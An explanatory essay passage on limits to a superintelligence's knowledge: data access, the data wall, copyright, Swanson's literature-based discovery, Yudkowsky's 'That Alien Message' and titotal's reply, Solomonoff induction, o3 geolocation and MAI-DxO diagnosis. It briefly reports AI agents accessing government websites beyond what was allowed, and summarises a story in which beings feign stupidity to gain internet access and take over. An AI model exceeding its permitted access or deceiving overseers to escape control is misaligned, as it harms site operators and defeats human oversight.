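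The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was interested in knowledge that people could not hand over even if they wanted to. "We can know more than we can tell," he wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966). His best-known example, from an earlier book, is riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to tip over steers into the fall, along a curve whose sharpness depends on the lean and the speed:

1/*r* = *g* tan *θ* / *v*²,

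where *r* is the radius of the curve, *θ* the angle of lean, *v* the speed and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. At half the speed, the same lean requires a curve four times as sharp. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and a beginner who learns it will still fall off.

Local skill of this kind can matter a lot. *Limits to Learning* mentions Arctic expeditions whose members starved because they did not know what the local Inuit knew about building igloos, hunting and making clothes.

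Sensors have since turned some of Hayek's local knowledge into data, including part of his shipping example. International rules now require larger ships to broadcast their identity, position and draught (how deep they sit in the water). Analysts use the draught to estimate how full a ship is, so a computer can track half-empty ships worldwide. But no sensor records the lowest price the shipowner would accept for the empty space. The owner has good reason to keep that price secret, and may not know it until somebody makes an offer.

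Polanyi's argument is also weaker than it was, because a neural network can learn from examples without anyone stating a rule. Recognising a face was another of his examples, and software now does it after training on photographs. Experts can also tell more than they might expect if someone questions them patiently. According to Anthropic, the biologist Iain Cheeseman used to interpret all his laboratory's data on groups of genes himself, and he estimates that he can recall the functions of about 5,000 genes. A doctoral student, Matteo Di Bernardo, worked with him to establish which sources he consulted, which patterns he looked for and what made a finding interesting. They then built those steps into a system that runs on Anthropic's model Claude. The work depended on Cheeseman's willingness to help, and someone has to repeat it for every other expert.

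AI systems may collect far more if they are widely used. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reported that users were sending the chatbot 18 billion messages a week by July 2025. If the average message has 50 tokens, that is about 47 trillion tokens a year, three times as much text as Meta used to train the model described earlier. Many of these messages concern the sort of thing Hayek had in mind, such as a late delivery, a difficult customer or a machine that makes an odd noise. A developer whose systems worked in most offices and factories would know much more about local circumstances than any planning office ever did, though it would still miss whatever people chose not to mention.

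### Digital records and the data wall

Most of the paper in the world's libraries and archives is not online. Google counted about 130 million different books in 2010, and by 2019 it had scanned more than 40 million, less than a third. Archives are much further behind. The US National Archives hold over 13 billion pages of paper records and aimed to put 500 million online by 2026, under 4%. The main obstacles are money and labour, which a superintelligence with robots or a large budget could overcome.

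Even a public database can be hard for an AI to use. In a case study reported by Anthropic, a researcher and her team asked several AI agents to retrieve genetic sequences from one such database, NCBI Virus. The records were in a form suited to people clicking through a website, and the best models did not retrieve them accurately enough to build reliable datasets. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% once the team gave the agents a conventional program that fetches the right records the same way every time.

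The supply of text on the web is large but limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated that the indexed web contains about 510 trillion tokens and the whole web, including pages that search engines don't index, about 3,100 trillion. After adjusting for text too poor to be useful and for the benefit of training on good text more than once, they put the usable public stock at about 300 trillion tokens, though it could be anywhere from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. If the trends of the time continued, the largest training sets would reach this limit, often called the "data wall", between 2026 and 2032.

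Training sets have kept growing. Meta's 15 trillion tokens were a twentieth of the estimated stock, and Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion, about an eighth. Alibaba had used earlier models to write some of that text and to extract some of it from PDF files. Developers also increasingly rely on training in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Genewein and colleagues think that data of this kind, which a system generates by acting in simulations and in the real world, may let developers overcome the limited supply of text fairly smoothly.

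A model that practised on problems it set itself would gain skill more than information. It can practise algebra this way because a program can check the answers, but it can't learn how deep a particular well is by practising.

A developer hits the data wall, where it runs out of new public text, only once its model has trained on nearly all of it. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year reads 30 million words a year, and would need about 900,000 years to read Qwen3's training set. Models therefore already satisfy the weak reading of information access for public text, even though their parameters lose most of the wording.

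### Permission, privacy and copyright

Website owners have become much less willing to let AI companies collect their pages. They usually refuse through a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should leave alone. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined these files and the terms of service at 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets, including C4, a cleaned-up snapshot of the web from 2019. In a single year, robots.txt restrictions put off limits at least 5% of the text in C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

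In July 2025 Cloudflare, a network company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new sites. More than a million of its customers had already chosen to block them.

But a robots.txt file is only a request, and crawlers can ignore it. TollBit, which has an interest in the problem because it helps publishers charge AI firms, found that AI crawlers ignored such requests in about 13% of their visits in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3% two quarters earlier. Restrictions also don't remove copies that already exist, so they limit a system's access to new material much more than to old material.

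Private and secret records are harder to get. In *Removing Knowledge* (2004), the historian Peter Galison guessed that the classified literature is five to ten times as large as the open literature that reaches libraries. His figure is rough because he is an outsider, and much of the classified material is surely dull. But if he is close, a system that had read everything in every library would have read only a minority of what governments and scholars have written.

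Copyright works differently, because it protects the wording of a text and not the facts in it. A court decision of September 2026 shows how this applies to data that someone has organised. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) describes how ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. ROSS had about ten million opinions, which nobody owns, but it lacked a large set of examples to teach its system which passages answer which questions.

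Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it comes from. A contractor for ROSS wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages marked as great, good, topical or irrelevant. Its staff used Westlaw headnotes to write thousands of the questions, and the "great" answer was usually the passage Westlaw had linked to the headnote. The trial judge found the copying of 2,243 headnotes so close that no reasonable juror could deny it.

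The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the decision against ROSS. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright, and that copying them to build a direct competitor was not fair use, the rule in US law that allows some copying without permission. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*, this was the first US appeal ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for misapplying "merger", the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea that can be expressed in only a few ways. The doctrine is relevant to headnotes because there are few ways to state a point of law in a sentence or two.

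The ruling has little direct bearing on chatbots, since the court noted that ROSS's system only returned existing passages rather than writing new text. The ruling leaves the ten million opinions free to all, but ROSS could not take the work of the people who had read and sorted them. A system that could read and sort all ten million itself would not need the headnotes, so rights in organised data restrict a machine less as its inference improves. Rights in the underlying records, or simple secrecy, would restrict it as much as before.

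### Out of date or untrue

Records go out of date at different speeds. A fact about the Roman Senate stays current, while a report of space on Hayek's half-empty ship can be out of date within days. Language models are already months out of date when they are released, and search makes up for this only where someone updates the source. Pages also vanish. *When Online Content Disappears* (Pew Research Center, 2024) found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 could no longer be reached ten years later.

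A complete and current record can still be wrong. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared journal articles about 12 antidepressants with the US drug regulator's files. The regulator knew of 74 trials and judged 38 of them, or 51%, positive. Someone who had read every journal article but not the files would have thought that 94% were positive, because most of the unsuccessful trials were either unpublished or written up so that they looked successful. A careful reader might have been suspicious of so much success, but would have needed the regulator's files to know which trials were missing.

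### What is already public

The losses so far make it easy to underestimate how much a good reader could find in records that are open to everyone. In 1986, the information scientist Don Swanson published *Fish Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge*. People with Raynaud's syndrome have attacks in which the blood vessels of their fingers and toes narrow, usually in the cold. Swanson, who was not a doctor, compared two sets of medical articles:

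1. Articles on fish oil reported that it makes blood less viscous, makes platelets less likely to clump together and makes blood vessels less prone to narrowing.
2. Articles on Raynaud's syndrome reported that patients tend to have viscous blood, platelets that clump and vessels that narrow too readily.
3. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's syndrome.

Both halves of the argument had been published, but the two groups of researchers rarely cited each other, and apparently nobody had combined the halves. In 1989, a small controlled trial by Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues found that fish oil delayed attacks in patients whose Raynaud's was not caused by another disease, but not in the others. By then, Swanson had found a similar set of overlooked links between migraine and magnesium.

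Swanson's method yields hypotheses, and many of them will be false, since a substance that affects blood flow is connected in some way to many diseases. But he needed no laboratory or privileged access. This is a problem for the view in *Limits to Learning* that data is nearly everything, because the data was already in libraries. With millions of articles in print, there are probably many more such links than anyone has had time to look for.

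A case from September 2026 suggests that AI can find patterns in existing data that specialists and conventional software miss. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had found an unknown system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers also first noticed CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool, as an odd pattern of repeats in bacterial DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, explains why such patterns are easy to miss. DNA databases hold billions of protein sequences and double in size every four years. Conventional software can search them, but it sorts results by features chosen beforehand, so it misses oddities nobody expected. A specialist might notice such an oddity but cannot read billions of sequences.

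Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) describes how Anthropic set about 950 Claude agents to work for 21 hours on reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. The agents collected more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on the best 20. In one report, an agent had noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside a known enzyme, each about 200 letters long, next to a gene for a partner protein. The whole search used 215.6 million tokens. Reading that many tokens of ordinary English would take a person more than five years full-time.

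Nobody knows what the system does. In the company's laboratory data, the repeats produced separate short RNA molecules when the virus infected a bacterium, so the repeats probably have some use. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report, whose authors concede that they "have not shown that the RT is active" (the RT is the enzyme). *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, cites a biologist's widely shared complaint that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does.

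Whether the find was new is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had studied the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The group had not published this, but it had shared unpublished work with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, according to an article that The Irish Times republished from The New York Times in 2026, *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that work. The company replied that it knew of no earlier publication on the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biologists had no access to them.

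Mestre told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He did not accuse Anthropic of taking his work deliberately and said he could not prove that it had. He thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company implied. Anthropic's own documents partly support this. The announcement describes only "high-level direction" from scientists, while the technical report says the search ran without human intervention but the report's authors directed the analysis that followed.

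If the agents found the repeats by themselves, the case shows that databases anyone could search held a fact no one had published. That would be true even if Mestre had found the repeats first, and another specialist, Seth Shipman, told The New York Times that many in the field know about these systems. If the model instead learned of the repeats from Mestre's conversations, the case would be about access to private records. No evidence of that has emerged, but Mestre has stopped using Claude anyway, and a system can collect unpublished knowledge only from people who trust it enough to share it.

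### Access that someone grants, sells or loses

If someone copied a superintelligence onto a computer with no network connection, it would keep its memory and reasoning, but it could consult only what was in its parameters and on the computer's disks. Its access to information depends on the people who hold the records as well as on the system, so access can change overnight even if the system does not.

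People and companies give some access to their information for free, as when a user lets an assistant read their email. They also sell access. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google had agreed to pay the discussion site Reddit about $60 million a year to use its posts. A superintelligence that could earn money could make many such deals.

It could also steal information. Human intelligence was enough for hackers to steal the background checks of 21.5 million people from the US government's personnel office, in a breach that came to light in 2015. Some AI systems already access websites they should not. OpenAI has notified the operators of six Australian government websites that its agents had accessed them, according to Bot Mutiny, and is spending more than $500,000 a day to review its records for unintended activity.

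Companies, courts and governments therefore have real influence over this ability, but little over processor speed or memory size. They can keep sensitive records off networks, give an agent only the files its task requires, and log what it opens. These measures only protect information that has not already got out, and they could also prevent useful discoveries. The medical records that a hospital locks away might have led to another finding like the one about fish oil.

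Institutions will find it harder to protect secrets that a reader can work out from public records. Bot Mutiny also reports that in 2026 a researcher at Princeton used public records and an AI coding agent that cost $20 to work out the order in which Georgia's voters had cast 1.52 million ballots. Anyone who knows the order in which people arrived at a polling station could use such a list to learn how they voted. Every record involved was public, so a rule about access would have made no difference. Election officials would have to remove the order from the data before publishing it, for example by shuffling the ballots thoroughly and keeping no record of the shuffle.

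## How much can be inferred from little evidence?

As the Georgia ballots show, good inference can partly make up for poor access to information. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the boldest claim for this in his short story *That Alien Message* (2008), arguing that a superintelligence could come up with Einstein's theory of gravity after seeing three frames of video.

### The flickering stars

The story takes place on an Earth where the average IQ is 140 and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one every second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. Astronomers record each change as a bit, a one or a zero. The changes stop after about a month and a half. The 4,194,304 bits seem to form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns, with 32 bits in each cell.

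Researchers then have ten years to think, and two theories survive. The grid is either a picture of objects in five-dimensional space or a cellular automaton, a pattern whose cells change by fixed rules. To avoid fooling themselves, they show bright students only the first 32 rows and check how well the students' theories predict the other 224. The second grid fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automaton theories predicted. The third grid shows how the objects accelerate, and the fifth looks almost exactly as physicists expect.

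The senders are slow and rather stupid. Humanity pretends to be stupid too, persuades them to give it internet access, and gets its own tiny machines working in their world. This takes three of the senders' days, or half a billion years for people.

To the senders, people are the superintelligence. Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity, the theory that gravity is a curving of space and time, by the third frame of a falling apple. The theory would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis, compared to Newtonian mechanics", but the machine would be considering it. A single frame might be enough if it showed a bent blade of grass.

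Humanity has more to work with in the story than the machine has with its webcam. Before acting, people read the senders' physics papers and learn more from the experiments than the senders did. They also trick the senders' laboratories into making proteins that humans designed. The takeover therefore depends on the senders' measurements and equipment as well as on inference from a few pictures.

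### What one bit can rule out

Yudkowsky agrees that there is a limit. Each further bit, he says, cannot be expected to remove more than half of the remaining probability. The limit follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing probabilities in the light of evidence. For two rival hypotheses, A and B, it is:

new odds of A against B = old odds × (probability of the evidence if A is true / probability of the evidence if B is true).

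Suppose a drawer holds 1,000 coins, one of which has two heads, and someone takes out a coin without looking. The odds that it is the two-headed one are 1 to 999. A two-headed coin always lands heads, while an ordinary coin does so half the time, so each toss that lands heads doubles the odds. After ten heads in a row, they are 1,024 to 999, slightly better than even.

To get the limit, suppose that hypotheses with a share *p* of the probability predict that the next bit will be 1, and the rest predict 0. The bit is 1 with probability *p*, and then it removes the share 1 − *p*. It is 0 with probability 1 − *p*, and then it removes *p*. On average it removes

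*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than one half and reaches one half only when *p* is one half. A surprising bit can remove far more, but nobody can count on being surprised. If *p* is 0.9, the average is only 18%.

A yes-or-no answer that rules out half of the remaining hypotheses provides one bit of information. About 30 such answers can single out one of a billion equally likely hypotheses, because 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824, and 33 can single out any person on Earth. If each answer is 90% predictable, it provides only 0.47 bits on average, and singling out one of the billion hypotheses takes about 64 answers.

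Even a small webcam frame, 640 pixels by 480, has more than seven million bits before compression, so Yudkowsky is right that the limit alone is little comfort. He compares it to the power of a supernova, which is also limited, but not enough for a fireproof suit to protect against it. He also names two other limits that matter more for the apple. A repetitive message carries no more information than its compressed version, and a bit carries no information about anything it isn't correlated with.

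### An ideal reasoner

Bayes' rule needs starting probabilities but does not supply them. In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to set them. In Solomonoff induction, every hypothesis is a computer program that outputs a stream of data.

1. List every possible program.
2. Give a program that is *ℓ* bits long a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup>, so that each extra bit halves it.
3. Discard every program whose output does not match the data so far.
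4. Among the programs that remain, compare the total weight of those that output 1 next with the total weight of those that output 0. This gives the probability of each.

Suppose the data consists of 01 repeated for about a million digits. A program that repeats 01 forever fits the data, and so does one that repeats 01 for that long and then prints only zeros. But the second program has to specify where to switch, which usually takes about 20 more bits, so it starts with about a millionth of the first program's weight. The method is a numerical version of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

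Solomonoff proved that if a program generates the data, his method's total prediction error stays below a fixed limit, however much data there is. The limit is proportional to the length of the shortest such program, so a universe with simple laws would be quick to learn. This supports Yudkowsky, who points out that our universe's physics is not very complicated.

The proof is less helpful when there is little data. A program's length depends on the programming language, and a language with a built-in command for curved space would favour general relativity. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other using a translator of fixed length, so the choice of language matters less as data accumulates. After only three frames, that choice could still determine which theory ranks first. The top-ranked program also has to reproduce the whole video, including the position of the camera and the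 marks on the apple, and the law of gravity may be a small part of that.

Universal AI, or AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, adds the choice of what to do. It gives every possible plan a value:

value of a plan = sum, over all programs *q* that fit the past, of 2<sup>−*ℓ*(*q*)</sup> × the total reward that *q* predicts for the plan.

AIXI takes the first step of the best plan, observes the result, discards the programs that predicted something else, and calculates again. A plan can include experiments, so AIXI would run one whenever the expected benefit of knowing the result outweighed the reward given up by running it.

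No computer can run AIXI. It would have to determine which programs will ever produce the right output so that it could discard the rest, and some programs run forever without producing any. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually stop, and the same obstacle applies here. Hutter also described a reduced version that ignores programs longer than *ℓ* bits and allows each of the others *t* steps, which takes about *t* × 2<sup>*ℓ*</sup> steps per decision. A limit of 1,000 bits, about one sentence of text, leaves some 10³⁰¹ programs to run, compared with about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

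A real machine therefore needs shortcuts for finding promising hypotheses, and nobody knows how good those can get. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that even a superintelligence will never come close to using its data efficiently. His claim about the apple requires inference far better than any human's, but not close to the best possible.

### Three frames of an apple

A computational physicist who writes as titotal replied in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), accepting that the first few images would teach a machine a great deal. One image rules out an enormous number of possible worlds. A second, in which the apple has turned slightly, could reveal that it is a solid, three-dimensional object, because marks near the middle have moved further than marks near the edge, and some have disappeared around one side while others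 have appeared on the other.

A third frame makes it possible to calculate acceleration. If the apple's positions in frames Δ*t* apart are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, then

acceleration = (*x*₃ − 2*x*₂ + *x*₁) / Δ*t*².

At 30 frames a second, a falling apple drops about 1.1 cm further in each interval between frames than in the one before. Three frames give the machine only one measurement of this difference, so it needs a fourth to check whether the acceleration is constant.

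After that, new frames soon add very little, because frame 21 mostly repeats what the first 20 showed. More pixels do not help either if they contain nothing new, as in titotal's example of a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on. Yudkowsky himself makes this point about repetitive messages.

A falling apple also has many possible explanations. The camera might be in an accelerating spaceship, the ground might exert a constant force on everything, or objects might accelerate unless something stops them. Ockham's razor does not favour Newton's explanation, because it requires an unseen body about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture, with its centre millions of times further away. The video also could not reveal that gravity weakens with the square of the distance, because its strength changes by only about one part in three million over a one-metre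 drop.

A video of two apples would even count against Newton, whose law says that they attract each other, because they fall side by side and do not visibly draw together. For apples of 0.1 kg each, half a metre apart, the attraction is

*F* = *Gm*²/*r*² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1²) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons.

Dividing the attraction by an apple's mass gives each apple an acceleration of about 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s². The post's figure is less than a tenth of this, apparently because titotal left out the division. Alone in empty space, the apples would meet after about 30 hours, not the five days given in the post. In the first ten seconds, each would move about 1.3 nanometres, roughly a millionth of a millimetre. By titotal's estimate, a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with 0.02 newtons, which is more than seven billion times the attraction.

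A machine could reduce the breeze's effect by averaging over many videos. If each measurement is off by about a millimetre at random, the error in the average shrinks with the square root of the number of measurements, so detecting 1.3 nanometres would take more than 500 billion ten-second videos. Averaging would still fail if the two apples alter the airflow in a way that pushes them together, because it does not remove an error that is always in the same direction.

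Physicists get around this by isolating the variable they care about. When Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between lead balls in 1798, he used large balls of about 160 kg, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. titotal writes that "this type of experiment cannot be conducted by accident."

Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's takes still more careful measurement. Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds (just over a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory can explain. (The post gives 38, an early estimate.) Starlight that grazes the sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Astronomers needed long records of precise telescope observations to detect the first effect and a solar eclipse to measure the second. Neither correction to titotal's numbers affects the argument, because all of these effects are still far too small for a webcam to detect.

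The post also gives readers a picture of an apple and one of some grass to study, and reveals only later that both are computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither theory of gravity. A machine that inferred general relativity from these pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

### Considering a theory and believing it

Yudkowsky's claim can be read in two ways. In titotal's reading, the machine would rate Newtonian gravity highly after three frames, and would give general relativity a fairly high probability after one frame of an apple and one of a blade of grass. Bayes' rule is enough to reject the part about general relativity. For an apple falling near the Earth's surface, the two theories' predictions differ by about one part in a billion, so a webcam video is equally probable under both. The video therefore can't change the odds between the theories or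 which one the machine prefers, however much computing power it has.

Yudkowsky's words support a weaker reading, in which the machine merely considers general relativity among other theories. This is trivially true of Solomonoff's ideal reasoner, which considers every computable theory before it sees anything. It would be an achievement for a machine that can examine only a limited number of theories, but it isn't absurd, because Bernhard Riemann described the geometry of curved space in 1854, about sixty years before Einstein used it. Even the rival explanation with the spaceship helps a little, because Einstein started in 1907 from the idea that a person in a closed room cannot tell gravity from acceleration. A webcam can show the fact behind that idea, that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate.

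But Einstein also knew the results of decades of experiments on light, electricity and magnetism, which had led him to special relativity in 1905. Without those results, a machine would have much less reason to pick curved space-time over the other elegant theories on its list.

The weaker claim is therefore plausible, but it matters only if the machine could use what it had learned to achieve something. As titotal remarks, a monkey at a typewriter could type out Newton's equation. A machine with general relativity on its list could at least plan useful observations, such as photographing the next solar eclipse. That could save decades of thought, though somebody would still have to take the photographs.

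### Locating a photograph

Unlike the machine with the webcam, which starts from nothing, language models have already learned a great deal about physics, plants and road signs, so they can use a small clue to choose among explanations from their training.

In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that OpenAI's model o3 could name the exact California beach in an ordinary picture of sand and surf. The following month the blogger Scott Alexander tested o3 on harder pictures and described the results in Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*. One picture came from Google Street View, and the rest were old photographs of his own that had never been online. He removed the files' metadata and flipped the pictures left to right.

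| Picture | Where he took or found it | o3's first guess |
|---|---|---|
| A featureless plain | Texas–New Mexico border | The right region, with a point about 110 miles away |
| Rocks and the flag of an imaginary country | Near Gorak Shep, Nepal | Just north-east of Gorak Shep, within 8 km |
| A messy student bedroom | Northern California | Ohio, offered only as an example |
| A close-up of a lawn | Westland, Michigan | The Pacific Northwest |
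| The house with that lawn | Westland, Michigan | Richfield, Minnesota |
| A close-up of brown water | The Mekong in Thailand | The Ganges, with the Mekong fourth |

o3's Nepal guess drew partly on prior information about where people take pictures. A circle with a radius of 8 km covers about one part in 740,000 of the Earth's land, so choosing the right one would take about 20 bits if every place were equally likely. But people take far more photographs on the way to Everest than on most mountains, so fewer bits had to come from the picture itself. One of Alexander's readers thought that anyone might have guessed Everest from the flag. Other readers' tests, in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, gave mixed results. In a set of ten pictures, o3 identified the exact resort in Costa Rica but placed a picture of central Illinois in Japan, 10,500 km away. It did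 best at places that tourists photograph.

The river picture shows how much one relevant fact can help. o3 had reasoned that the brown colour made the Mekong less likely, because dams upstream now trap silt and the water has become clearer. When Alexander tried again and added that the photograph was from 2008, o3 moved the Mekong from fourth place to first, though it chose a stretch more than a thousand miles from the right one.

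A larger test suggests the ability is real but less extraordinary than it seemed. For *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026), Goedecke gave OpenAI's models 200 public photographs. He also tried the long prompt that Piper had developed for o3 and Alexander had used.

| Model | Median error | Within 25 km | Within 500 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, short instructions | 83 km | 58 of 200 | 176 of 200 |
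| o3, Piper's instructions | 102 km | 59 of 200 | 172 of 200 |
| GPT-5.4 | 163 km | 26 of 200 | 148 of 200 |
| GPT-5.5 | 157 km | 39 of 200 | 161 of 200 |

The models may have seen some of these pictures in training, but that would not explain why the newer models did worse. Skill at reading faint clues evidently does not improve automatically with general ability. On another benchmark, the best AI systems of 2025 were near the top of the human range, about level with professional players of GeoGuessr, the game of guessing where a Street View picture was taken.

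Alexander was relieved that o3 relied on clues people can understand, such as vegetation and the colour of the sky, and that it failed when a picture held too few of them. But o3 can fail even when a picture contains enough information to identify the location. A botanist who knew which grasses and weeds grow in Michigan might have recognised the place from the lawn.

### Choosing the next question

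Microsoft's AI system MAI-DxO chooses its own questions and tests, as a doctor does, rather than only recording what passes in front of it, as a webcam does. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the system's results in October, on the day they appeared in *Science*.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine into a kind of game.

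1. The player, an AI system or a physician, reads two or three sentences about a patient.
2. The player asks questions and orders tests. A second AI model, which has the full case file, gives only the information requested.
3. The player commits to one diagnosis, and a third model compares it with the published answer. A diagnosis counts as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment.

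In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors. The first lists the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities in a Bayesian manner after each finding. The second chooses the tests that best distinguish between them. If four diseases are equally likely, a reliable test provides one bit of information if it is positive for two of them, but an average of 0.81 bits if it is positive for only one. The third doctor argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth tracks costs, and the fifth checks for errors.

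In the published study, MAI-DxO was right on 83% of the very hard cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Choosing questions well also saves money. In the 2025 version, o3 alone got 78.6% of the cases right at an average cost of $7,850, while o3 with MAI-DxO got 79.9% right for $2,397.

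However, the cases were simulated. When a player ordered a test that the published case did not mention, the model with the case file made up a plausible result, so some of the evidence came from a system that already knew the diagnosis. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as possibly inappropriate, and agreed that none had revealed the diagnosis. Real patients forget symptoms or describe them badly, and some never get a definite diagnosis. Microsoft also compared its system with individual physicians rather than with teams of specialists.

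Part of the lead probably comes from recall. Books and the internet raised the physicians' score by 14 points, and a language model can recall a great deal about rare diseases without looking it up. The same difficulty arises in Good's chess problem, where it is hard to tell whether a player has reasoned well or merely recognised the position.

Still, this is stronger evidence of superhuman inference than the photographs are, and data from real patients lend it some support. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another study in Science, in which OpenAI's older model o1 outperformed physicians on a range of tasks that included real emergency cases. The summary suggests that such models may be most useful early in a patient's care, when information is limited. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially'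 like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft next plans to test its system at a Boston hospital, where it will help decide how urgently patients in the emergency waiting room need care.

### When thought has to wait

Some questions take a year to answer, much longer than the hour a blood test may take. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. The company has said that going from the search for a biological target to a candidate molecule took about 18 months. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that the first patient had received a dose in a Phase 3 trial, the large test that normally comes before approval.

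The trial will recruit 320 people at 47 centres in China, according to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026). Each will take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and neither patients nor doctors will know which. The main measure is how quickly patients lose lung capacity. Recruiting so many patients and reviewing the results also take time, so approval is probably three to four years away even if all goes well.

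An earlier trial, published in Nature Medicine in 2025, was encouraging. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose had gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo had lost 20. But each group had only about 18 patients, so chance could explain much of the difference, and 12 weeks of data cannot show what the drug does in the tenth month. A superintelligence could make a better estimate than anyone else from the same results, but it could not look up the answer, because no large trial of the drug has yet run long enough to provide one.

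Such a system could still speed things up. Treatment takes only one of the three or four years, and better organisation could shorten the recruitment, analysis and paperwork that take up the rest. The system might also find an early sign in the blood that predicts lung function a year later, though regulators would want evidence from long trials before they trusted it. Faster design alone would achieve much less. If the drug takes about eleven years from the first search to approval, designing it instantly would save about a seventh of that time.

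Clever planning can also reduce the number of experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 compounds kills a certain bacterium, and that each test takes a week. A chemist could test all the compounds at once in 1,000 separate dishes, but ten dishes can be enough. The chemist gives each compound a different ten-digit binary number, then adds to the first dish every compound whose first digit is 1, to the second every compound whose second digit is 1, and so on. If the compounds do not interfere with one another, the bacteria die only in the dishes that match the 1s in the effective compound's number, which identifies it. This method uses a hundredth of the dishes but still takes a week.

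### Simulation in place of experiment

A simulation that reliably predicted the result could remove even that week. Engineers already trust simulations when they know the physical laws and have enough computing power, as they do when calculating the path of a space probe.

Physicists know the laws that govern chemistry very well, but the calculations are often too large to do exactly. An exact quantum description of *n* particles with two possible states each can take 2<sup>*n*</sup> numbers. For 50 particles that is about a million billion, and for 300 it is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Chemists therefore use approximations and check them against measurements to find where they fail. Quantum computers may eventually handle some of these problems directly.

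A neural network can sometimes learn to predict quickly what is slow to find by experiment. AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein in minutes or hours, where laboratory work can take months or years. But it learned to do this from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had determined over several decades. Knowing a protein's shape is also far from enough to predict how a drug will affect a patient.

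Where nobody knows the mechanism, a simulation can only repeat its programmer's assumptions, and titotal's computer-generated apple moves however the animator chose. A simulated patient contains only the biology that researchers have discovered and put in. A drug that harms the liver in some unknown way would look perfectly safe. (In chaotic systems, tiny errors in the starting conditions also grow until the forecast is useless, even when the laws are known exactly.)

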